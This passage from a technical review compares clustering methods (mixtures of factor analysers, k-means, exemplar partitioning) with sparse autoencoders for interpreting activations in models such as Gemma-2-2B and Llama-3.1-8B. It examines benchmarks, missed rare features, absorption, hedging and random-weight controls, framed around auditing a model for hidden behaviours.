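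Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. The researchers set the initial centroids by running k-means on 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent on 100 million activations to make the data as probable as possible.

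Some regions held a single word in different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as films. In one region for the word "National", moving towards the centroid promoted words such as "Institute" and "Museum", while separate directions promoted words about sports leagues and government bodies. The individual directions are not unique, because rotating a region's ten directions within their subspace leaves the model equally good, so an auditor has to interpret the subspace as a whole.

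Broad concepts often covered several regions. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise formed a wider area for emotions. The distances between centroids supply some of the connections that SAE latents lack.

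### Is 0.96 against 0.29 a fair comparison?

Shafran and colleagues report that, on average, 0.96 of an MFA's description of an activation was interpretable, compared with 0.29 of an SAE's. They split 50 activations per method into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by that of all the parts. An MFA has two parts per activation, the centroid and the offset from it, while an SAE has one for every active latent.

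The judges answered different questions for the two methods. For an MFA's offset, graduate students looked at the activation's nearest neighbours within the region and at the most distant members. The offset counted as interpretable if the students could find any concept that the activation shared with its neighbours and that was weak or absent in the distant examples. For an SAE latent, a language model decided whether an existing label from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, was relevant to the token in its context. A latent with a real meaning but a poor label would fail, and the AxBench scores suggest that poor labels are common.

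The language model agreed reasonably well with the students on 100 SAE judgements (Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), so using it as the judge is probably not the main problem. The students saw examples for the offsets, while the language model saw only labels for the latents.

Weighting by length also favours the MFA. If a centroid were three times as long as the offset, a suitable label for the centroid alone would be enough for a score of 0.75. A centroid can be long partly because it includes a large component that all activations share, which carries no information about the particular text.

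The score also does not measure what a method fails to reconstruct. The SAEs had lower reconstruction errors than the MFAs at three of the four layers, but the MFAs did better at layer 8 of Llama. Bhalla and colleagues, who trained their own versions on Llama, found that an MFA explained about 55% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the SAEs they list.

The comparison therefore doesn't fairly measure how many units in each method have a meaning. It does show that an MFA gives a person far less to read per activation, and that what it gives usually makes sense. A fairer test would show the same judges examples for both methods and include mismatched examples to measure how often people see a pattern where there is none.

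### What the regions and directions do in a model

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the parts of an MFA correspond to information the model uses. In one set of tasks, a method must find where the model stores a city's country, language or continent, and change that fact by altering the activations. In a multiple-choice task, the method must do the same for the position of the correct answer. The scores below are percentages of successful changes, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows scores for DAS, a supervised method that uses labelled examples to search for the best subspace.

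| Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Multiple choice | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on every task, but it had the advantage of learning from the benchmark's own training examples. Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for these tests, with at most 250 regions, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The results don't show that a general-purpose MFA would have found the same facts in an open-ended audit.

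Two further tests on Gemma show what regions and directions each contribute. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centroids, the scores for facts about cities hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. They also tried a single factor analyser, which has directions but only one region. It matched the MFA on the facts about cities but reached only 35% on multiple choice. Either regions or directions alone were enough to find a city's country, but finding the position of the answer required both. An auditor who used only k-means could therefore find the facts about cities but miss most of the information about the answer's position.

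Steering with the general-purpose MFAs moved activations part of the way towards a centroid, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ, while steering with SAEs added a multiple of the dictionary vector. A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the unit's label, and each unit's final score was the one at its best steering strength. The median score for MFAs was about twice that for SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although SAEs did better in some settings. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

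Much of this gain comes from how the activation is moved. In a preliminary test on Gemma, centroids had a mean score of 0.24 when Shafran and colleagues moved the activation towards them, but 0.124 when they added the centroids to it like SAE vectors. The SAE's best mean was 0.195. A centroid seems to work as a point to move towards, and adding it to an activation that already contains the shared offset moves the activation to a different point.

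## Why rare and weak concepts are missed

The concept an auditor is looking for may appear in very few activations. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a user mentions a certain company, and the name appears once in every 5,000 tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens then contains about 20 relevant activations. K-means and SAEs both minimise squared error summed over all tokens, so a concept's weight in the objective is proportional to how often it appears.

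### What 20 tokens are worth to k-means

Suppose k-means has one centre for n points and gets a second, which splits the points into parts of m and n − m whose means lie a distance δ apart. The old centre was (n − m)δ/n from the first part's mean and mδ/n from the second's. Giving each part its own mean therefore lowers the squared error by

m((n − m)δ/n)² + (n − m)(mδ/n)² = m(n − m)δ²/n

If the 20 unusual tokens lie at a distance of δ = 10 from the rest, putting them in their own cluster reduces the total squared error by 20 × 99,980 × 100 / 100,000, or about 2,000. Splitting the common tokens into two equal groups only 0.5 apart reduces it by 50,000 × 50,000 × 0.25 / 100,000, or 6,250. So k-means splits the common tokens and leaves the unusual ones inside one of the halves, even though the unusual tokens are 20 times as far from the rest as the two halves are from each other. For isolating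 the unusual group to reduce the error more, the group would need at least 63 tokens, or a distance of about 18.

Adding more centres eventually helps. If later halvings also separated means by 0.5, splitting each half would reduce the error by 3,125 and splitting each quarter would reduce it by about 1,560, so the unusual tokens would get the fifth centre. But the common tokens of a real model differ in many ways, and every split that reduces the error by more than 2,000 comes first.

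Sampling can also remove a rare concept before clustering starts. The Qwen tree's regions came from a sample of about one in 25 recorded activations. If only 20 activations contained the concept, a sample of that size would miss all of them 44% of the time.

Leader clustering opens a new region for any activation far enough from every exemplar, even if no other token is similar. This is an advantage for rare concepts, provided that they appear before construction stops.

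Clustering can miss weak concepts. Suppose an activation matches an exemplar except for one added concept, whose component is at right angles to the rest. With a cosine-distance threshold of 0.3, the activation opens a new region only if that component is at least about as long as the rest of the centred activation. Weaker features get regions only at finer thresholds, as with the colour words, and even then the labels may omit them. Rumbelow gives the example of a feature for grammatical role that always accompanies a stronger feature for the word itself. A fine threshold may separate the roles, but a label based on what a region's members share may still name only the word. Subtracting the neighbouring regions before decoding a region might reveal the difference, though Rumbelow has not tested this.

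### The same preference in an SAE

Suppose a feature has strength s on a share p of tokens, and no existing latent reconstructs any of it. A latent for that feature lowers the average squared error by ps². For the company name, with strength 10 on 0.02% of tokens, the reduction is 0.02. For a feature with strength 0.5 on half of all tokens, the reduction is 0.125. If only one latent is available, the loss is lower when that latent represents the second feature.

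With a penalty of λ for each active latent, giving a feature its own latent lowers the expected loss by p(s² − λ), where p is the feature's frequency and s is its strength. At λ = 1, a latent for the feature of strength 0.5 raises the loss, however common the feature is. A latent for the company name still lowers it, if one is available. Rare features are therefore missed because there are too few latents, and weak ones because of the sparsity penalty. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they still leave a weak feature out of the code whenever k others are stronger.

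Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out a similar trade-off for families of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit. Each child is the parent's direction plus a detail of its own, of length α. When k children are active together, a latent for each child costs kλ and leaves no error. The parent's latent alone costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The parent alone is at least as cheap when

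λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children, the boundary is at λ = 2 when α = 1 and at λ = 0.5 when α = 0.5, so the weaker details disappear first. TopK SAEs trained on simulated data switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept the parent alongside some of the details, which the formula does not account for.

Rare features also take longer to learn. Only tokens that activate a latent update its dictionary vector, so rarer features get smaller updates on average. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses feature frequencies that fall off as a power law. If 16,384 features had frequencies in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, plain gradient descent would take at least 16,384 times as long to learn the slowest part of the dictionary as the fastest.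 With Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, a simplified analysis still gives a ratio of at least 128.

Their alternative, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for frequency and finds each code by repeated adjustment instead of in one pass. In a synthetic test with 16,384 features and as many latents, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the comparison SAEs did. The gain on a real model was smaller. With 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B, its best single latent per concept classified texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens. Those concepts were not chosen for being rare. BeFOND also needs more computation.

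### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The directions' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the artificial data.

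All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

A dictionary can miss many rare features and still reconstruct well because those features seldom occur. On this scale, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, while the rarest half, 1,600 features, account for less than 1%. Learning all 1,600 perfectly would therefore barely change the explained variance, so an auditor can't take high explained variance as evidence that the dictionary contains rare concepts.

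Rarity isn't the only cause of missed features. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types of SAE recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. They suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions. They doubt that this advantage extends to language models, because TopK SAEs, like the other types, did little better on Gemma-2-2B activations than controls with randomly fixed parts.

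Clustering would probably fail this test too. Each activation contains about 20 features of similar strength, so two activations that share one feature have an average cosine of only about 0.05. That is smaller than the random variation in cosines in 100 dimensions, which is about 0.1. Leader clustering can give a rare feature its own region only if the feature dominates the activations of the tokens on which it appears.

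### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, but they also change what the general latents respond to. In feature splitting, several latents in a large SAE together cover what one latent covers in a smaller SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This split does little harm because both latents are easy to recognise, but it gives the auditor more latents to read.

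Partitions split similarly. A lower threshold or a larger k divides a region into narrower ones, such as the Qwen tree's several regions for "in". The tree also keeps the parent region. With Exemplar Partitioning, an auditor can build a coarse dictionary alongside the fine one.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, the main latent for tokens that start with "s" responds to most of them but not to "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its dictionary vector includes some of the direction for starting with "s". The vector's cosine with that direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other tokens, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.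 After Chanin and colleagues removed the "s" component from its vector, switching it off had no significant effect.

This lets the SAE activate one fewer latent on every occurrence of "short", as in the earlier example of commas and punctuation marks. In a simulation with four features, the SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0.

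In an audit, a latent labelled "deception" might not respond to deception about one particular company, because a latent for the company's name has absorbed that case. The "deception" latent's top examples would show ordinary deception and would not reveal the gap. A general latent can therefore miss the rare special case that the auditor wants to find.

Clustering has no sparsity penalty, but it always assigns each token to only one region. A token in a region for "short" can't also be in a region for words that start with "s". An auditor knows about this limit from the start, whereas an SAE latent looks as if it covers every instance of its concept.

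Matryoshka SAEs already reduce absorption. To reduce it further, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "..." while collecting training activations, to break up words that usually occur together. The table gives their absorption scores for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, where a higher score means less absorption.

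| L0 | Pythia-160m, unmasked | Pythia-160m, masked | Gemma-2-2B, unmasked | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most at an L0 of 20 and slightly worsened the scores on Gemma at 80 and 160. Raising L0 from 20 to 80 improved the scores more than masking did.

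### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents has a different fault, called hedging, in which a feature with no latent of its own gets mixed into the latents of features that tend to occur with it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with a parent feature and a child feature that appears on a fifth of the parent's tokens. The single latent of a trained SAE should have represented the parent alone, but its vector also contained the child, at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

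Minimizing squared error produces this mixture. If both features have strength 1, a vector that points exactly at the parent leaves an error of 1 on the fifth of the parent's tokens where the child also appears, or 0.2 on average across the parent's tokens. Tilting the vector 13 degrees towards the child lowers the average to 0.153, because the total error falls more on tokens with the child than it rises on the others. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the latent is active on the same tokens either way.

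Chanin and colleagues also found hedging in a real SAE with 8,192 latents. When they added one latent and continued training, it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute in links to style sheets and other files, and had until then included part of the narrower concept. In further tests on SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell sharply as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. An auditor can't avoid both faults by choosing the right size, because larger dictionaries have more absorption and smaller ones have more hedging.

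Centroids are mixtures for the same reason. In a region where every activation contains the parent and a fifth also contain the child, the centroid has a child component of 0.2, close to the SAE's 0.25. An exemplar contains the child fully or not at all. With either a centroid or an exemplar, the auditor can list the region's members and look for the minority that contain the child. With an SAE, there is no such list for a feature that has no latent.

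The first levels of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively very small SAEs, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues proposed giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss, so that the two faults partly cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on three measures, including how well single latents detect concepts. However, no single weight can balance absorption and hedging for every pair of features.

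### The wrong L0 and the wrong text

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 that is too low or too high also produces mixed latents. In the first-letter tests, a low L0 gave latents that were usually right when active but missed many tokens, and a high L0 gave the reverse. Average results were best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Results varied by letter, though, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such test.

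The choice of L0 can greatly affect how closely a dictionary matches the true features. On a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest dictionary vector. Raising L0 from 20 to 100 increased it from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

A partition always has an L0 of one, so L0 doesn't need tuning. The user instead chooses a threshold or the number of centres. A poor choice merges concepts or scatters them over many regions, but it doesn't change the direction of an exemplar.

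Clustering and sparse dictionary learning both depend on the text sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the company's name appeared in every customer complaint in the sample and nowhere else, an SAE could represent the name and the complaint as one latent. Clustering would have the same problem, since no activation would contain one without the other.

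Masking may slightly reduce this dependence. On eight datasets that differed from the training text, it improved classifiers built on SAE latents by an average of 1.5 percentage points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. These classifiers still did worse than those trained directly on the activations.

A more direct remedy is to use text in which the suspected features occur separately. Exemplar Partitioning needs far fewer tokens than an SAE, so an auditor could build one dictionary from company emails and another from chat transcripts. An auditor can also check whether new activations are farther than the threshold from every exemplar, which would mean the original text contained nothing similar. The nearest equivalent for an SAE is an unusually high reconstruction error, but a weak feature would raise that error only slightly.

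## Benchmark scores and the controls they need

A few researchers have compared clustering and SAEs on the same model, and clustering often scored as well as an SAE or better. But they rarely tested the two methods under the same conditions. Partly random SAEs also score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the usual metrics.

### How much variance k-means explains

Explained variance compares the error of a reconstruction x̂ with the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

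1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often explain over 90% of the variance in a model's activations. This score alone may not show that activations are sums of a few features, because k-means, which approximates each activation with a single centre, can also score high. One researcher compared the two methods in a weekend experiment on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. The experiment used public SAEs for layers 3 and 4 and gave k-means as many centres as the SAEs had latents, about 4,000 or 16,000. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about the same as plain SAEs but less than better ones.

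The first version of this result put k-means at up to 90% explained variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched. A reader who tried to reproduce it got 60%, and readers then found two faults. The k-means scores used a different definition of explained variance from the SAE scores, and the code had not subtracted the mean. The mismatched definitions caused most of the change. Failing to subtract the mean barely mattered here, but it can greatly inflate the score. For example, if the activations are (11, 10) and (9, 10) and the reconstruction is always (10, 10), the correct score is 0%, but measuring variation from the origin gives 99.5%. The researcher concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

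The same reader ran k-means on GPT-2 with 3,072 centres and got about 87%, compared with about 95% for an SAE with an L0 of 32. The k-means description is much shorter, since naming one of 3,072 centres takes about 12 bits, while naming 32 active latents out of 3,072 takes about 250, before recording their strengths. In an earlier trial on GPT-2, the reader found that k-means performed about as well as a TopK SAE that used four latents per token.

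So high explained variance doesn't show that activations are sums of features. It doesn't show that they form clusters either, because k-means can also score well on data that vary much more in some directions than in others. The researcher made a quick attempt at a control with random data and got 70 to 85%, but warned readers not to trust the unchecked code. That figure can't be right for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, because information theory limits 16,384 centres in 512 dimensions to explaining 1 − 16,384^(−2/512), or about 4%, of the variance of new points. A more informative control would use Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, so that only the clusters were missing.

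Pythia-70M is also a very small model. Another reader expected its features to be mostly about single tokens, which suits clustering, and doubted that k-means would do as well on larger models.

### The decoy test

The researcher who built the Qwen tree tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognise a region from its examples. Each trial had two sets of 20 snippets, each containing a marked token and up to 25 tokens on either side. One set contained the 20 examples closest to a region's centroid, and the decoy set contained one example from each of 20 other regions. Gemini had to pick the set that came from a single region. In 500 trials, it was right about 97% of the time for the tree's regions and about 79% of the time for an SAE's latents, compared with 50% for guessing. With this many trials, chance alone can't explain the gap between the tree and the SAE.

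The likely explanation is how the researcher chose the examples. With 64 regions, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents and a smaller sample of activations, so each latent had about 39 candidates. Its top 20 were about half of those and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even at the tree's finest level, with 2,048 regions, the top 20 were the best 0.4%. The researcher points out this difference. A fair rerun would take the same fraction of candidates from both methods.

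The test would still be easy if the fractions were matched. The tree has several regions for the word "in", and a judge who sees "in" marked in all 20 snippets doesn't need to understand anything else about them. The score also doesn't measure the 160,000 members of a large region that are further from its centroid.

### Exemplar Partitioning on AxBench

Rumbelow compared Exemplar Partitioning with published AxBench results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. To use a region as a detector, Rumbelow rated each text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean. The region for each concept was chosen on labelled training texts and tested on new ones. For the best SAE result, latents were chosen by the same rule. Each score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, averaged over the 500 concepts.

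| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a trained intervention | training | 0.965 |
| Linear classifier on activations | training | 0.946 |
| Region mean, 5,796 regions | choosing a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | training | 0.931 |
| Prompted language model | none | 0.921 |
| Exemplar, 18,674 regions | choosing a region | 0.914 |
| SAE, best latent of 16,384 | choosing a latent | 0.911 |
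| Exemplar, 5,796 regions | choosing a region | 0.832 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | none | 0.755 |

The concepts came from labels of SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAE, so the result supports clustering, but only narrowly. Rumbelow reports ten versions, with five thresholds and either means or exemplars, and five of them beat the SAE. The bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains, scored within 0.006 of the best version. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to recognise most of these concepts, and the benchmark gives little information about concepts that a model expresses in unexpected words.

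The regions may also benefit from having graded scores. Every text has some cosine similarity to a region's mean, but an SAE latent is exactly zero wherever it is inactive. If a latent responds to 60% of the texts with a concept and to none of the others, the remaining 40% tie with the texts that lack the concept, and the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A graded score might have ranked some of the tied texts correctly. The test also uses the region means as directions, much as an SAE uses its dictionary vectors, and does not check which region a token belongs to.

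Some of the exemplars' success probably comes from having many to choose from. Each exemplar is just one stored activation, but when the best candidate was chosen for each concept, the 18,674 exemplars did slightly better than the SAE latents. Testing the same number of randomly drawn activations would show how much the clustering contributes. Rumbelow doesn't report this control.

For an open-ended audit, the main limitation is that the region was chosen using labelled examples. The result shows that one of the 5,796 regions was a good detector for "references to debugging processes and tools", but not that a person reading the regions' labels would have noticed it.

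### Reconstruction and editing

Rumbelow also ran parts of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary of 203 regions, using region means, explained 53% of the variance. A classifier given only how often a text's tokens fell into each region reached 82% of the accuracy of one given the activations. With 20,295 regions, this relative accuracy rose to 90.5%.

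Editing with the 203 regions worked badly on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about a city and leave the others alone. For example, after an edit that copies information from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of the success rate for the intended change and the rate at which other facts survive. The regions scored 0.06 for change and 0.49 for preservation, an average of 0.28. Making no edit would score about 0.5, with 0 for change and 1 for preservation. Replacing a whole activation with one representative destroys much of the other information in it.

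Korznikov and colleagues report an explained variance of 0.85 and an editing score of 0.72 for a trained SAE at the same layer. Their SAE had 73,728 latents and used 160 per token, whereas Rumbelow ran the reconstruction and editing tests only on the 203-region version. The lower clustering scores could therefore come from clustering itself, from the very coarse dictionary, or from both. An auditor can find a concept without reconstructing or editing activations, so these low scores matter less for finding a lead than for testing it afterwards.

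### How little the dictionaries overlap

If regions and latents represent the same concepts, they should respond most strongly to the same tokens. Rumbelow listed up to 100 top tokens for each region's direction and for each latent of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. The overlap score is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined length of the two lists, and Rumbelow counted anything above 0.5 as a strong match.

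With 203 regions, about one in five had a strong match among the latents, compared with about one in nine with 20,295 regions. The 203-region dictionary matched 0.3% of the latents, and the largest dictionary matched only 6.7%.

As Rumbelow acknowledges, the test can't establish that the methods find largely different things, although the result looks that way. Suppose 2,000 tokens in the sample mention football, and a region and a latent both respond to all of them. If they rank the tokens in unrelated orders, their top 100 lists will share about five tokens, for an overlap score of 0.05. Comparing all the tokens above a threshold, or having someone judge whether the two labels mean the same thing, would be a better test.

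### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can distinguish fully trained SAEs from SAEs whose training was restricted. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE on 500 million tokens. In the first, the dictionary vectors stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so a random projection determined what each latent could respond to. In the third, the dictionary vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, and chance is 0.5.

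| SAE | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test used GPT-4o-mini to label 200 latents and then predict from each label which of 100 passages activated the latent. The SAE whose dictionary stayed near its random start scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

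That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because this SAE was far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. Random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the dictionary could still learn a lot, and the encoder could learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random vector has essentially no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close.

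The stricter controls are more informative. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so training the encoder matters. But detection scores stayed close to the trained SAE's even when the dictionary was entirely random. A few of the tens of thousands of latents will track almost any common concept by chance. AxBench scores for both methods involve the same kind of selection.

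The trained SAEs were still better overall. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons across three model layers, and the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on detection and in 20 on editing. At the other two layers, trained and restricted SAEs all scored around 0.5 on editing, about what an edit that did nothing would get, so a tie there means little. The researchers recommend training restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. A score of 0.90 means much more if the control gets 0.60 than if it gets 0.87.

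### SAEs on untrained models

A different control keeps the SAE but removes what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted that explanation.

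In many settings, random and trained models scored similarly, especially at the largest model size. At the smallest size, the trained model was more clearly ahead. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to nearly chance, so the explanations did not score well regardless of the input.

The difference between the two controls suggests that the plausible labels come from regularities in the input. A random network still receives the same vector each time the word "river" appears, and some of that regularity persists through its layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "river", and the label will be correct even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models,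 latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

For an auditor, a latent that responds to offers of bribes in many different wordings is much better evidence that the model represents bribery than a latent for the word "bribe", which could come from the text alone. Responding to varied wording still isn't proof, because the noise control also produced latents that responded to many different tokens.

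### What clustering has been spared

The main comparisons have not yet applied either of these controls to clustering. The researcher who built the Qwen tree lists randomly initialised models as a test still to do, and Rumbelow reports no results on them. There is little reason to expect clustering to do better than SAEs here. If a random network gives each occurrence of "river" a similar activation, k-means will group those activations and the resulting region will easily pass the decoy test.

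Rumbelow controlled for vocabulary in one experiment. At the best layer of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 99 to 100% of harmful prompts fell into regions that contained only harmful prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so wording alone might have separated them. But k-means on counts of words and word pairs, with about the same number of groups, put only 27% of the harmful prompts into wholly harmful groups. The base models also separated the prompts much less well than the tuned ones. So the regions reflect something the models learned, at least for the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

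The clustering equivalent of a frozen dictionary would be a set of randomly chosen activations used as centres without fitting. Exemplar Partitioning is already close to this, except that it requires a minimum distance between exemplars. If random centres did equally well, an auditor could skip the clustering step, though rare activations would be less likely to get a centre.

### Known and unknown concepts

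SAEs have also failed to outperform simpler methods in larger tests. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model discuss a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

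Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these tests start from a known concept. If someone already wants to detect basketball players, an SAE can only lose information, because it computes its code from the activation. They argue that its advantage is finding concepts that nobody specified. Errors also matter less in discovery, because once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label texts for that concept without using the latent.

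The distinction is useful and describes an auditor's problem well, but the negative results still matter. When a detector can use only one latent, a low score means that no single latent tracks the concept well, so an auditor reading the latents one by one would have trouble discovering it. Checking leads afterwards can remove false concepts but not recover missing ones. In the test with 3,200 known features, most SAEs missed over 90% of them.

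AxBench supplies the concepts in advance, so the narrow win for Exemplar Partitioning is also not evidence that clustering is better at discovering concepts.

The strongest positive evidence that Peng and colleagues cite is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which headlines get more clicks. Its method trains an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, then selects the latents that best predict the outcome and has a language model describe them. On three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, while no rival method had more than 24.

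Movva and colleagues justify this procedure with an inequality. Let Z record whether a latent is on, Ẑ whether a text fits the latent's description, and Y the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive strength S is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property. They prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Here recall and precision measure how well the description matches the latent. Suppose a latent shifts the average outcome by 0.3, both measures are at least 0.9, and both the latent and the description apply to 5% of texts. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at most about 0.11, so the described concept must shift the outcome by at least 0.19. The inequality also holds if Z records whether a text belongs to a cluster, because it doesn't require Z to come from an SAE.

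One of the rival methods, BERTopic, clusters text embeddings, but it also has its own way of preparing, grouping and describing texts. Its lower score therefore doesn't show what would happen if k-means replaced the SAE and everything else stayed the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) similarly found that SAEs gave more coherent topics than strong rival methods on text and image datasets. They also argue from theory that latents represent themes rather than directions for steering. That argument is consistent with using SAEs for discovery, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing clusters with an SAE.

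Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) give a closer comparison in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used an SAE with 128 latents, four of them active per post, to find topics such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. They then ran k-means with 128 clusters on the same embeddings. Of the SAE's latents, 83 matched a cluster one-to-one and only six matched none. Ten clusters matched no latent. In most of the remaining cases, one method split what the other merged.

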